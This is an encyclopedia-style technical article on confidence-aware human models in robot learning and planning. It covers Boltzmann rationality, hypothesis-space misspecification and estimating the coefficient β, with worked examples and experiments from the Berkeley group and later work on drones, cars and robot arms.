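# Confidence-aware human models in robot learning and planning

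## How robots infer what people want, and what they assume (before 2018)

A confidence-aware human model combines a mathematical model of a person with a running estimate of how well it explains the person's behavior. Robots use it to infer what someone wants from them or predict where someone will walk, and they rely on the result only as far as the estimate warrants. Anca Dragan and her collaborators at the University of California, Berkeley, began this work in 2018. Before then, most methods for inferring what people want assumed that the robot's model included the person's true goal or preferences among its options.

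In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) illustrate the problem with a robot arm carrying a cup near a person. She wants the arm to keep farther away from her, so she pushes it away. The robot doesn't measure its distance to people, but it does measure the distance to the table, which her push also happens to change. Its calculations are correct but don't include her actual wish, so it concludes that she wants the cup nearer the table and moves lower for the rest of the task. Bobu and her colleagues call this unintended learning.

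### Objectives as weighted features

In this literature, an objective is a formula that scores behaviour. Some authors write it as a cost to minimise and others as a reward to maximise, which differ only in sign. Few people could write down their own objective. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could state the right trade-off in numbers.

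They assumed instead that the objective is a weighted sum of features, and much later work on robots kept that assumption. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as the cup's height above the table. A weight says how much the feature counts, and the usual symbol for the whole list of weights is θ:

cost of a path = θ₁ × (feature 1) + θ₂ × (feature 2) + …

The designer chooses the features, and the robot learns their weights. The robot's hypothesis space is the set of weightings it can consider.

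Inverse reinforcement learning methods learn the weights from behaviour. They look for a reward that would make the behaviour sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) provided early algorithms for the inverse problem.

An invented example with two features, path length and height above the table, shows the inverse step. The weight on length is fixed at 1, and the weight on height, h, is unknown. Path A scores 4 for length and 9 for height, and path B scores 6 and 3. A person guides the robot's arm by hand along B, which makes B a demonstration, a complete example of the task. If she prefers B, its weighted total, 6 + 3h, must be less than A's, 4 + 9h. From this one demonstration, the robot can infer that h is greater than one third, so height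 matters to her.

Suppose B also passes farther from her body, and she chose it only for that reason. The inequality and the answer stay the same, because the calculation could include her reason only through a third feature, which the designer did not supply.

Even with the right features, the answer is seldom unique. Here, every value of h above one third fits the demonstration equally well. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note the extreme case, in which every weight is zero and any behaviour is optimal. Much of the early research was about choosing among rewards that fit, and less was about rewards that the features could not express. Abbeel and Ng aimed to perform as well as the demonstrator, without necessarily recovering her true weights. They proved that if the true reward is a weighted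 sum of the features plus a leftover term, the learner does worse than the demonstrator by an amount at most proportional to the largest value of that term.

That is reassuring when the leftover is small. But for the woman beside the robot arm, the leftover is everything she was trying to convey, and the algorithm gives no estimate of its size.

### The Boltzmann model of a person

People do not act optimally under any formula, and guiding a seven-jointed arm is awkward even for someone who knows exactly what she wants, so the robot's model of her has to allow for error. The standard choice is the Boltzmann model, which takes its form from statistical physics. It treats the person as noisily rational, meaning that she can take any action but is exponentially more likely to choose better ones.

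P(action) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the action)

The probability of each action is its right-hand side divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all the actions available to her. The coefficient β controls how strongly she favors lower-cost actions. Suppose she has two actions whose costs differ by 1. With β = 0, the costs have no effect, and she picks each action with probability one half. With β = 1, she picks the lower-cost action about 73% of the time, and with β = 5, more than 99% of the time. As β grows without limit, the model approaches a person who always picks the lowest-cost action.

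Ziebart and colleagues derived the same form from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over paths match the feature totals in a set of demonstrations, and the principle selects the one that adds no further assumptions. In that distribution, a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. They fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, describing each route by 22 counts, such as miles of each road type and number of left turns. On trips held back from training, the route the model rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a model based only on expected travel time. Weighted features can therefore capture much of what people care about. The model treats the remaining fifth as noise, but it may reflect either inconsistency in the drivers' choices or something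 they cared about that none of the 22 counts recorded.

Their formula has no separate β because the overall size of the weights can have the same effect. Doubling every weight while halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* and hold the length of the weight vector at 1. The β values for different hypotheses can be meaningfully compared only when this length is fixed.

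Where β did appear explicitly, researchers typically fixed it in advance and treated it as a trait of the person, roughly her skill or care. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes its version of the coefficient as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. A footnote says that the probabilities should strictly be conditioned on the coefficient too, but that it is treated as a plain parameter for simplicity. The Berkeley group later estimated β from the person's behavior and interpreted it as a measure of how well the robot's model described her.

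Cognitive scientists had already recognized that a noise coefficient can absorb behavior that a model doesn't otherwise explain. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) used the Boltzmann model to explain how observers guess where someone is heading, so the unknown θ is a destination instead of a set of weights. The paper begins with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. A model that allows her only one fixed goal has to treat the reversal as noise, while a model in which goals can change can better explain it as a change of goal.

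Sixteen people watched animations of a figure moving among three marked goals and judged which one it was pursuing. Baker and colleagues compared these judgments with each model's predictions, using six preset values of β between 0.25 and 4. The single-goal model's predictions had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.83 with the human judgments, depending on β, while the best version of the changing-goal model reached 0.98. In a second experiment, a new group saw a whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. With β at 0.25, the correlation was 0.60 for the single-goal model and up to 0.95 for the changing-goal model.

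These correlations show that none of the listed β values made up for the missing hypothesis. They are correlations with what observers believed, so they don't establish which model is right about the mover.

### Which hypothesis is right, and whether any is

Demonstrations take time, and people standing next to a robot often push it instead. Robots traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gave way for safety and then returned to its planned path, so the person had to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued that a push is usually deliberate and carries information about the objective. In their method, the robot treats a push as a correction and uses it as evidence about θ, then updates its weights and replans the rest of the task.

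The researchers tested the method on three tasks, in which participants had to correct the angle of a cup, its height above a table, or the arm's path past a laptop. In all three, the learning robot required less effort and less contact time from people. The researchers had chosen the desired behaviour and shown it to the participants, and they state that they assume the relevant features are given. The experiment shows that people can set the weights on known features by pushing the robot, but it was not designed to test what a push does when the relevant feature is absent.

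The method's ability to generalise is a strength, but it makes that second case worse. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a fuller account of the same approach, explains that the robot should learn an objective and not merely a corrected path because an objective applies beyond the original correction. If someone pushes the arm closer to one table, it will also keep closer to the next. A mistaken lesson about tables carries over just as readily.

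A robot can use Bayesian inference to avoid settling on a single answer. It starts with a prior probability for every hypothesis and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the person's actions if that hypothesis were true. It then divides each product by the sum of the products, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Ramachandran and Amir applied this to inverse reinforcement learning because a handful of observations usually fits several reward functions about equally well, and a distribution preserves that ambiguity better than a single best guess.

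What the distribution records is uncertainty among the hypotheses on the list. Suppose a robot has two, which it considers equally likely:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability it gave to the push | Prior × likelihood | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the cup nearer the table | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 99% |
| She wants the cup farther from the laptop | 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 | 1% |

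A small probability does not by itself count against a hypothesis. When thousands of different pushes are possible, even the most likely one may have a probability of 0.001. But suppose further that the most likely push under each hypothesis had a probability of 0.2. Compared with that, what the person did was very unlikely under both hypotheses. The robot is still 99% certain of the first, because the first gave the person's push 100 times the probability that the second did.

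The answer would also have been 99% if the likelihoods had been 0.1 and 0.001, because only their ratio affects the result. More evidence of the same kind makes the problem worse. If she repeats the push, still trying to get the arm away from her, the ratio becomes 10,000 to 1 and the robot's certainty rises to 99.99%.

The robot could detect that something is amiss from the total it divides by, here 0.000505, which is the probability that the model as a whole gave to the push. In practice, a program may never compute this total. Ramachandran and Amir's sampling method moves from one candidate reward to another by comparing their probabilities, so it needs only ratios. They note that this is convenient because the total, called the normalising constant, is hard to calculate.

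Bobu and colleagues point out that existing methods, including those that keep a full distribution, treat human input as evidence about *which* hypothesis is correct and never consider whether *any* of them is. The case where none is correct is called misspecification. A wide spread of probability over the known objectives is not a reliable sign of misspecification, which can leave the robot unsure among them or, as in the table, almost certain of one.

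### Why a larger hypothesis space is only a partial remedy

The robot in the opening example could handle that particular push if distance to people were added to its features. On a small enough problem, one can go further and give every state its own reward, as Ramachandran and Amir did in their formulation, which they tested on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. Even then, a person may care about something that the description of the states does not record. A complete table of rewards is also impossible for an arm moving through continuous space beside someone's furniture and belongings.

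The Berkeley researchers describe their work as complementary to efforts to build richer models, but they expected some part of what a person wants to remain unlearned however far those efforts got. In 2018 they wrote that "any model, by definition, will ultimately fail" to capture the motives behind some human actions. The 2020 paper makes the milder claim that any model *could* fail. Bobu (2020), in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, says that no model can account for every possible situation in advance. This argument is more about what designers can foresee than about mathematics, and it seems hard to dispute for household robots, because a designer can't know what a stranger keeps on her kitchen table or that some of it is fragile.

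The alternative is to let the robot enlarge its hypothesis space whenever people do things it cannot explain, but it would have little data for doing so. Bobu and colleagues (2020) warn that recomputing the best space from human input risks overfitting to the most recent observations, and the 2018 paper had already described a single correction as a very limited training set compared with the number of features that might be missing. For example, the push away from the body would fit a concern for the person's own space, but it would fit equally well a wish to protect something beside her or to keep the arm out of her line of sight.

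## Predicting a walking person with a model that may be wrong (2018–2026)

A few seconds of behaviour are seldom enough to identify a destination or feature missing from a model, but they can be enough to estimate a single number. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used the Boltzmann coefficient β, usually called the rationality coefficient. They renamed it "model confidence" and took a low value to mean that the model was poor, not that the person was erratic. If a woman walks around spilled coffee that the robot cannot see, she is behaving sensibly and the robot's model is wrong. The robot re-estimated β as the person walked.

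The running example is a small quadcopter crossing a room 3.66 metres square while a person walks through it at about 1 metre per second. The quadcopter plans to move at no more than 0.25 metres per second in any direction, and flying over her head counts as a collision. It cannot outrun her, so it must start moving out of her way early.

### Updating confidence after each step

The model assumes that she is walking straight to a known destination. It gives each possible step a value, which is minus the length of the step and minus the distance that would then remain. Suppose her steps are a metre long and the destination is far away. A sideways step is then worth about 1 less than a direct one, and a step backwards is worth 2 less. Only the differences matter, so the values can be written as 0, −1 and −2. With two candidate values of β, the Boltzmann model gives these probabilities:

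| Step | Value | Probability if β = 10 | Probability if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the goal | 0 | 99.995% | 35.0% |
| Sideways | −1 | 0.0045% | 33.3% |
| Away | −2 | 0.0000002% | 31.7% |

After each step, the robot updates its belief in each β by Bayesian inference. A sideways step favours the low β by about 7,300 to 1, while a direct step favours the high β by only about 2.9 to 1, so the robot needs nine direct steps to offset one sideways step. If it starts with equal belief in both values, one direct step raises its belief in β = 10 to 74%, and one sideways step cuts it to about 0.01%.

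The imbalance arises because β = 10 puts nearly all the probability on one step. If she takes that step, β = 10 gave it at most three times the probability that an even spread over three options would have, but if she takes another, there is almost no limit to how many times lower the probability from β = 10 can be. It seems right for a machine flying near people to lose trust in the model quickly and regain it slowly.

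Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, because the update has to be fast. Bajcsy (2022) gives a fuller account of the method in a doctoral thesis, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, and reports that five values were enough to improve clearly on a fixed β.

So far, every old step counts as much as the latest one. That is a mistake if the model's fit changes, as it does when she passes the spill and walks straight again. The robot therefore lets its belief drift back toward the starting point between observations. Bajcsy writes the rule as follows, where ε is a small probability that β has changed:

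new belief = (1 − ε) × old belief + ε × starting belief

If ε is 0.1 in the example, the belief in β = 10 rises back above one half after three direct steps instead of nine. It still falls abruptly. Smoothing caps it at 95% before each observation, and one sideways step lowers it from 95% to about 0.3%.

### When the destination is also unknown

If she might be going to any of several places, the robot keeps a belief over pairs of a destination θ and a value of β. In the earlier example of the push, the robot became 99% certain of one of two bad explanations because it could compare them only with each other. Here that problem is fixed by also pairing each destination with a low β, under which almost any step is unsurprising. If she heads for a listed destination, the pair with that destination and a high β gains the most probability. If she heads somewhere else, all the high-β pairs lose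 probability to the low-β ones, and the robot can detect that none of its destinations explains her walk.

When θ has many possible values, keeping a belief over every pair of θ and β values becomes impractical. Fisac and colleagues suggest instead keeping one running estimate of θ and updating β as though that estimate were correct. The quadcopter estimated walking speed this way, by averaging recent measurements. Fisac and colleagues add that a fall in confidence can show when it is worth the effort to estimate θ again.

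### The forecast

To predict where she will be, the robot calculates the probability of every next step, and of every step after that, for each β. This gives a map of her possible positions at each future moment for each β. The robot then averages the maps, weighting each by its belief in that β. In the example, the probability that she is two metres closer to the goal after two steps is more than 99.9% with β = 10 and about 12% with β = 0.05. As the robot's belief shifts toward the lower β, the forecast spreads out.

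Even a wide forecast can miss the worst case. Low β describes someone who picks each step almost at random, and random steps tend to average out, whereas a person heading for a destination the model doesn't include keeps going the same way. At β = 0.05, five sideways steps in a row have a probability of only 0.4%, yet anyone walking to a door on that side would take those steps. Bajcsy compared the forecasts with the forward reachable set, which is every place the person could physically reach in the time. The region with a probability above 1% filled much more of that set at low β than at high β, but its share shrank the further ahead the robot looked. Another method in the thesis avoids this averaging by using the model only to rule out very unlikely actions and guarding against all the others.

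### From forecast to flight path

A quadcopter never follows a plan exactly, because of its inertia and gusts of air. FaSTrack, a planning framework that some of the same researchers had developed, calculates in advance how far the quadcopter can stray from any planned path and supplies a controller that keeps it within that limit, which is a box around the planned position. For each future moment, the robot adds up the forecast probabilities of all the places where the person would collide with a quadcopter anywhere in the box. If the total is more than 1%, the planner rejects that position. This is cautious because the quadcopter will occupy only part of the box.

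The risk over a whole path is harder to calculate, because where she is at one moment depends on where she was just before. Treating the moments as independent would greatly exaggerate the danger, and Bajcsy points out that with short enough time steps the estimated risk would approach certainty. Fisac and colleagues instead use the highest probability at any single moment as the risk for the whole path. This is a lower bound, because the chance of a collision at some point can't be smaller than the chance at the worst moment. The total risk can be much higher. For example, a path with twenty moments, each with a 0.9% risk, passes the 1% test, but if each moment's risk came from a different possible walk, the total would be 18%.

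The paper acknowledges that the approximation "will err on the side of optimism", but argues that the robot replans constantly and can change course as the estimated risk rises. Replanning does help, because the robot rarely flies a whole path as first planned. But it doesn't support the abstract's claim of a "quantitative, probabilistic safety certificate" or the introduction's claim that paths are collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability". The approximation gives only a lower bound on the risk, and keeping that bound under 1% cannot certify that the risk itself is under 1%. Replanning also works only if a safe path still exists when the danger becomes apparent, which is far from assured when the robot moves at a quarter of the walker's speed.

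Later accounts make weaker claims about safety. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019), the journal version, keeps the planner but describes its paths as collision-free only "to a good approximation". Bajcsy says that the method cannot provide a strong safety certificate, and that even a guarantee for one plan would not generally cover later plans.

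The model also assumes that the person ignores the robot. Fisac and colleagues consider this plausible for a small drone meant to stay out of people's way, and they argue that anyone who does avoid it only makes a collision less likely. But a person who steps aside for the robot leaves the predicted path, which lowers the robot's confidence in the model and makes it more cautious.

### The test on recorded walks

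Sixteen people each walked through three settings while a motion-capture system recorded them, giving 48 walks. In one setting, the robot's model was complete. In another, the person had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the model. In the last, the person walked to two known goals and then back to the starting point, which was not on the robot's list of goals. The researchers replayed each walk to a simulated quadcopter, once with β inferred and once with it fixed at each of two extremes, 0.05 and 10. They measured how close the quadcopter came to the person and how long it took to reach its goal.

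| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Unseen coffee spill | Larger with inferred β | Shorter with inferred β |
| Unknown goal | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

Estimating β had no disadvantage when the model was right, and it saved time in both settings where the model was wrong. The evidence on safety is thinner because it comes only from the spill. In that setting, even the quadcopter with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people than the one that inferred β, although constant low confidence in the model would be expected to keep it farther away. This is possibly because a very diffuse forecast leaves many individual spots below the 1% threshold.

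The comparison also leaves out any moderate fixed value, such as β = 1, so it can't show whether the benefit comes from adapting β or just from avoiding extreme values. It uses recordings of people, who therefore couldn't react to the robot. The team also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but as a demonstration rather than a measured comparison.

### Drivers who react

Ignoring how people react to the robot is a more serious limitation on the road, where merging often depends on another driver making room. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) modelled two cars as players in a game. The leader chooses a course expecting the follower to adapt to it. The robot car infers whether the human driver is leading or following, together with β, which now measures how well the game model fits the human's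 driving.

Tian and colleagues used the result in a safety monitor, a program that takes over from the car's ordinary planner when a collision is about to become unavoidable. A worst-case monitor guards against everything the other car could physically do, so it intervenes often. Their monitor ignores manoeuvres that are very improbable under the game model. As β falls, it ignores fewer manoeuvres, and at the lowest β it guards against all of them.

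In 20 simulated roundabout merges with drivers who behaved as the game model assumed, the new monitor overrode the planner at a rate of 4.7, compared with 23.3 for the worst-case monitor. With a distracted driver who ignored the robot, the rates were 41.7 and 42.1, so the new monitor behaved almost like the worst-case one. There were no collisions in either case.

Tian and colleagues then removed each part in turn. Without β, 25% of the merges with the distracted driver ended in a collision. With β but a model in which drivers ignore the robot, there were no collisions, but the override rate was 24.7 even when the other driver was cooperating. So β protected the robot from a bad model but did not improve the model, and a robot that always has low confidence in its model behaves much like one without a model.

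They also ran the monitors on 200 recorded interactions between human drivers. Their own monitor flagged fewer interactions as unsafe than the worst-case monitor, but it still flagged some ordinary driving.

### Confidence in a neural network

Many driving systems predict other cars with neural networks, which have no Boltzmann coefficient to estimate. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) used Trajectron++, which predicts a normal distribution over the other driver's steering and acceleration. As a substitute for the coefficient, they divided the distribution's variance by a number β between 0.03 and 1. A β of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, and lower values widen it.

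Nakamura and Bansal tried this on a recorded scene in which a driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane. Confidence fell sharply as the turn began and recovered once the network's predictions caught up. The simulated robot car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped in time. Without β, it detected the danger at 10 metres and crashed. However, they had chosen two rare manoeuvres, this one and a driver running a stop sign, and had tuned the lower limit on β by hand so that both ended safely.

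Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, again including Bansal, ran a broader test with less favorable results in *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors as Forward Reachable Set Estimators* (2025). They trained a predictor on driving in Singapore and tested monitors there and in Boston, altering recorded scenes to create collisions and counting how many each monitor missed. They compared the earlier method with one that first calibrates the predictor by conformal prediction, which widens the predicted regions until they contain the true outcome in a chosen share of past cases, here 95%. Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only while new cases resemble past ones, so they also tried adding β to detect when new cases differ.

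| Monitor | Collisions missed, Singapore | False alarms, Singapore | Collisions missed, Boston | False alarms, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β without calibration | 36% | 7% | 56% | 7% |
| Calibration alone | 3% | 9% | 13% | 5% |
| Calibration and β | 0% | 16% | 7% | 9% |

The results in the first row are partly due to a setting rather than the idea itself, because that monitor guarded against only the central 3% of the predicted range of controls. Even so, β could not make up for a predictor that was already badly overconfident. Adding β to a calibrated predictor roughly halved the misses in the unfamiliar city but caused more false alarms in both cities.

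### More people, and faster

The original method calculates a probability for every cell of a grid, which is slow and gets slower with each additional person. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full calculation with sampling. It draws 8,192 combinations of β and destination from the robot's current belief and simulates a walker for each. The walkers do not affect one another, so a graphics processor can move them all at once.

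A ten-step forecast for one person took 8 milliseconds, or about 125 forecasts a second. This was 300 times faster than a plain Python version on an ordinary processor, but only about 30 times faster than a compiled version on the same processor. In experiments with a wheeled robot in a real room, the program produced 45 forecasts a second for two people and 11 for five people. The five-person test also had more possible destinations.

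Greater speed did not solve the earlier problems. With several people in the room, the forecasts covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious, so Lu and colleagues excluded fast movement from the forecasts for anyone standing still. Their planner penalised a position only when its estimated collision probability reached 10%, compared with the 1% limit in 2018. They saw some near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to people moving in ways the model did not predict, and they suggest adding FaSTrack's error limits. They also noticed that people often changed course because of the robot, although their model, like the 2018 one, assumes that people do not react to it.

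## Learning from a push or a demonstration the robot may not understand (2018–2020)

A quadcopter can respond to low confidence in its forecast by giving the person more room, and a robot arm learning someone's preferences can respond by learning less from what she does. Bobu and colleagues developed this idea for pushes later in 2018 and extended it to full demonstrations in 2020. As before, β measures how well the model fits, but θ is now the weights on features instead of a walker's destination.

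### How discounting follows from Bayesian inference

As in the walking example, the robot keeps a joint belief over θ and β. When β is 0, costs have no effect in the Boltzmann model, so the person's action is equally likely under every θ and doesn't change the robot's belief about θ.

In the earlier example of a push with two bad explanations, the robot became 99% certain that she wanted the cup nearer the table. A joint belief prevents this. Suppose that 100 different pushes are possible, so that each has a probability of 0.01 when β = 0. If the robot starts with equal belief in four pairs, her push has this result:

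| Hypothesis | β | Probability it gave to the push | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer the table | High | 0.001 | 4.8% |
| Farther from the laptop | High | 0.00001 | 0.05% |
| Nearer the table | 0 | 0.01 | 47.6% |
| Farther from the laptop | 0 | 0.01 | 47.6% |

The robot's total belief in the table hypothesis is now 52%, up from 50% before the push. If she repeats the push, it falls back to 50.2%, whereas without β it rose to 99.99%. If the push had fit the table hypothesis better, with a probability of 0.2 at high β, the robot would have become about 95% certain of that hypothesis. In effect, a hypothesis now has to predict her push better than chance as well as better than the other hypotheses do. The robot then plans the path with the lowest expected cost under its belief, so a push that it can't explain hardly alters the plan.

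This works only because θ has a fixed length. Otherwise, weights a hundredth of the usual size with β = 100 would give the same predictions as full-sized weights with β = 1, and β could be high even for a hypothesis that explained almost nothing.

### Estimating confidence from one push

Updating a belief over every pair of β and θ is too slow while someone is holding the robot's arm, especially when the weights can take any value. For pushes, Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β first and use it to decide how much to change θ.

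The robot records the push as a list of torques, u, with one number for each joint. It then works out what path she might have intended, using a rule from Bajcsy and colleagues:

bent path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × U

Here U contains the push at the moment she made it and zeros at every other moment. The matrix A spreads the change smoothly along the path, and μ sets the size of the change. The robot adds up each feature along the bent path and compares the totals with those of the planned path. It might find that her push lowered the cup.

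The next step assumes that she decides which feature values she wants and then gets them with as little effort as possible. The robot searches for the smallest push, u\*, that would have produced the same feature values as her push. If she wanted the cup lower and pushed straight down, u\* will be close to what she did. But the woman who pushed the arm away from her body lowered the cup only incidentally. A much gentler downward push would have lowered it just as far, so most of her effort is unexplained.

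Treating effort as the cost in the Boltzmann model gives, after an approximation,

P(u) ∝ β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(|u|² − |u\*|²))

where |u|² is the sum of the squared torques, k is the number of joints and λ is the cost of effort. The exponential favours a low β when she used more effort than necessary. The term in front favours a high β, because a model that expects efficient pushes concentrates its probability near u\*. The best estimate balances the two. Taking the logarithm and setting its slope with respect to β to zero gives

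β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u\*|²))

For an arm with seven joints, let λ = 1 and |u|² = 10. If the smallest equivalent push has |u\*|² = 9, the wasted effort is 1 and β is 3.5. If |u\*|² = 2, the wasted effort is 8 and β is about 0.44.

The estimate also depends on how hard she pushes. If features change in proportion to the push, doubling its strength without changing its direction multiplies both squared terms by four. In the first case, the wasted effort rises from 1 to 4 and β falls from 3.5 to 0.875.

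### From confidence to a smaller update

To interpret a β of 0.44, the robot has to compare it with typical values. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes for which they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature, and calculated β for each. They fitted one chi-squared distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the β values from explainable pushes and another to the rest. For example, if a β of 0.44 were three times as common among unexplainable pushes as among explainable ones, a robot that started with even odds would give this push a 25% probability of being explainable.

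That probability feeds into the change in the weights:

new θ = θ − α × w × (features of bent path − features of planned path)

The learning rate α sets the size of the ordinary update, and the factor w, which lies between 0 and 1, scales it. To compute w, the model multiplies the probability that the push is explainable by the probability of the new feature values if it is. It then computes the same product for an unexplainable push, whose effect on the features it treats as random scatter around the planned values. The factor w is the first product divided by the sum of the two. If w is 1, the update is the ordinary rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, and if w is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push. If w is 0.25, an ordinary update of 0.4 to a weight becomes 0.1.

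People often disturb several features at once by accident, so the robot estimates β separately for each feature it has. Losey and colleagues describe a simpler way to handle clumsy pushes, in which the robot updates only the feature the person most likely meant to correct. This helps if the robot has the intended feature, but otherwise it still picks one of the others and learns the wrong thing about it.

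### Two experiments with pushes

Bobu and colleagues had twelve people push a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup along a set path. They asked the participants to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup, and allowed one push per run. The robot did not learn at this stage. The researchers calculated β afterwards, giving the robot a different set of features each time, so the same push could be explainable with one set but not with another.

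β was significantly higher for explainable pushes (p = 0.0017). It was close to 0 for unexplainable ones and varied widely for the others, which the researchers attribute to differences in how well people made the correction. A clumsy push about a familiar feature can therefore look like a push about a missing one. The unexplainable pushes also changed the known features by appreciable amounts, so an ordinary learner would have drawn lessons from them.

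A second experiment, in which the robot did learn, used the distributions fitted to these pushes. Twelve people with no experience of the arm each did four tasks. In two, the robot carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant used both the ordinary update and the confidence-based one, in random order and without knowing how either worked. The researchers showed them the path to aim for so that everyone taught the same objective.

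The main measure was regret, the gap between the features of the path the robot took and those of the desired path. When the relevant feature was missing, the confidence-based update significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001) and made the weights move around less (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, so that the robot could understand the person, the update made no significant difference to regret (p = 0.9991), and any difference was tiny compared with the variation in the data.

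In the tasks with a missing feature, the robot avoided learning the wrong thing, but it did not learn the right thing either. Bobu and colleagues stress in the 2020 paper that their method doesn't let the robot "magically learn the correct behavior". A robot with no feature for the cup's angle has no weight it can change to keep the cup upright, so the person has to correct it again on the next run.

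The survey results fit this reading. Participants reported less unintended learning with the confidence-based update, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. For unintended learning, the paper reports F(1,7) = 9.15 and p = 0.0046, but that F value with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.02. The difference would be significant at the 5% level either way.

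The group's published code, *beta adaptive pHRI*, includes the one-feature-at-a-time rule as a third option, but the user study compared only the other two. Corrections to cup height and cup angle were also among those used for calibration, so the study can't show how well the fitted distributions would work for other features.

### Four cases with demonstrations

A demonstration contains a whole path, and the robot can analyse it afterwards, when speed matters less, so Bobu and colleagues calculated the joint belief directly. They paired each of 19 sets of weights on three features (efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop) with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The Boltzmann model also needs a total over all possible paths, which they approximated with 1,500 sampled paths. They acknowledge that their sampling method has no theoretical justification, but report that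 it works well in practice.

Twelve people guided the arm from a cupboard shelf to a spot just above the table. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. The other two passed too close to the laptop. Combining all twelve reduced the robot's uncertainty about the weights but lowered the most probable β to about 1, compared with 100 for one of the best demonstrations. The lower β is reasonable because the group was less consistent than its best member.

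They then asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, for which the robot had no feature. Here the robot detected that it didn't understand, as the researchers had hoped. Its belief spread almost evenly over the 19 sets of weights, with most of the probability on the lowest values of β, and combining the demonstrations strengthened that result.

The same request had a different outcome when the person started from another position. Some paths that avoided the body now happened to avoid the laptop too, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Other people took a short route that ignored the laptop, and one such demonstration gave low confidence. With all twelve combined, the robot still favoured the laptop, though less confidently than when people had been avoiding it on purpose. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the mistaken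 inference is still reasonable, since the robot can do its original task using the other feature. That holds only while the two features are correlated. If someone moves the laptop, a robot that has learned to avoid it may carry the coffee straight past her.

The last case went wrong although the robot had the feature. The researchers defined closeness to the table as the sum of the cup's distances from it along the whole path. The best way to satisfy that definition is to lower the cup to the table immediately and then move it along just above the surface, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore left the robot unsure, though from all twelve together it inferred the right weights with reasonably high confidence. The researchers treat this as a feature that is hard to demonstrate. The problem could equally be that the formula didn't capture what people mean by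 keeping a cup close to a table, in which case the robot was right to be unsure.

### Why the estimate can mislead

A high β shows only that some hypothesis fits the input. With three features and 19 sets of weights, an accidental fit is fairly unlikely, but it becomes more likely as the hypothesis space grows. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, because in a rich enough space some hypothesis can nearly always explain a single input. They propose collecting more input, and more varied input, since one wrong hypothesis is unlikely to explain all of it. This is hard to apply to the method for pushes, which has to judge each push as it comes. A richer model would be missing fewer features, but its larger hypothesis space would make the remaining gaps harder to detect.

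Low β is also ambiguous. The person may want something outside the hypothesis space, or the Boltzmann model may describe her choices poorly, and the authors acknowledge that their approach can't distinguish the two. Someone who always pushes at an odd angle because of a sore shoulder would look much like someone who wants something the robot's hypotheses don't include.

More data of the same kind would not necessarily resolve this. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. A person who always chooses the best action for a reward behaves exactly like one who has the opposite reward and always chooses the worst action. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, and argue that preferring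 simpler explanations doesn't rule out the absurd ones, so inferring the reward requires assumptions that can't be learned from observation.

In the work on pushes, Bobu and colleagues could label the calibration pushes as explainable or not only because they had told participants what to correct. Training AI systems on human judgments has a similar requirement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers can't identify a person's rationality coefficient without a calibration reward function.

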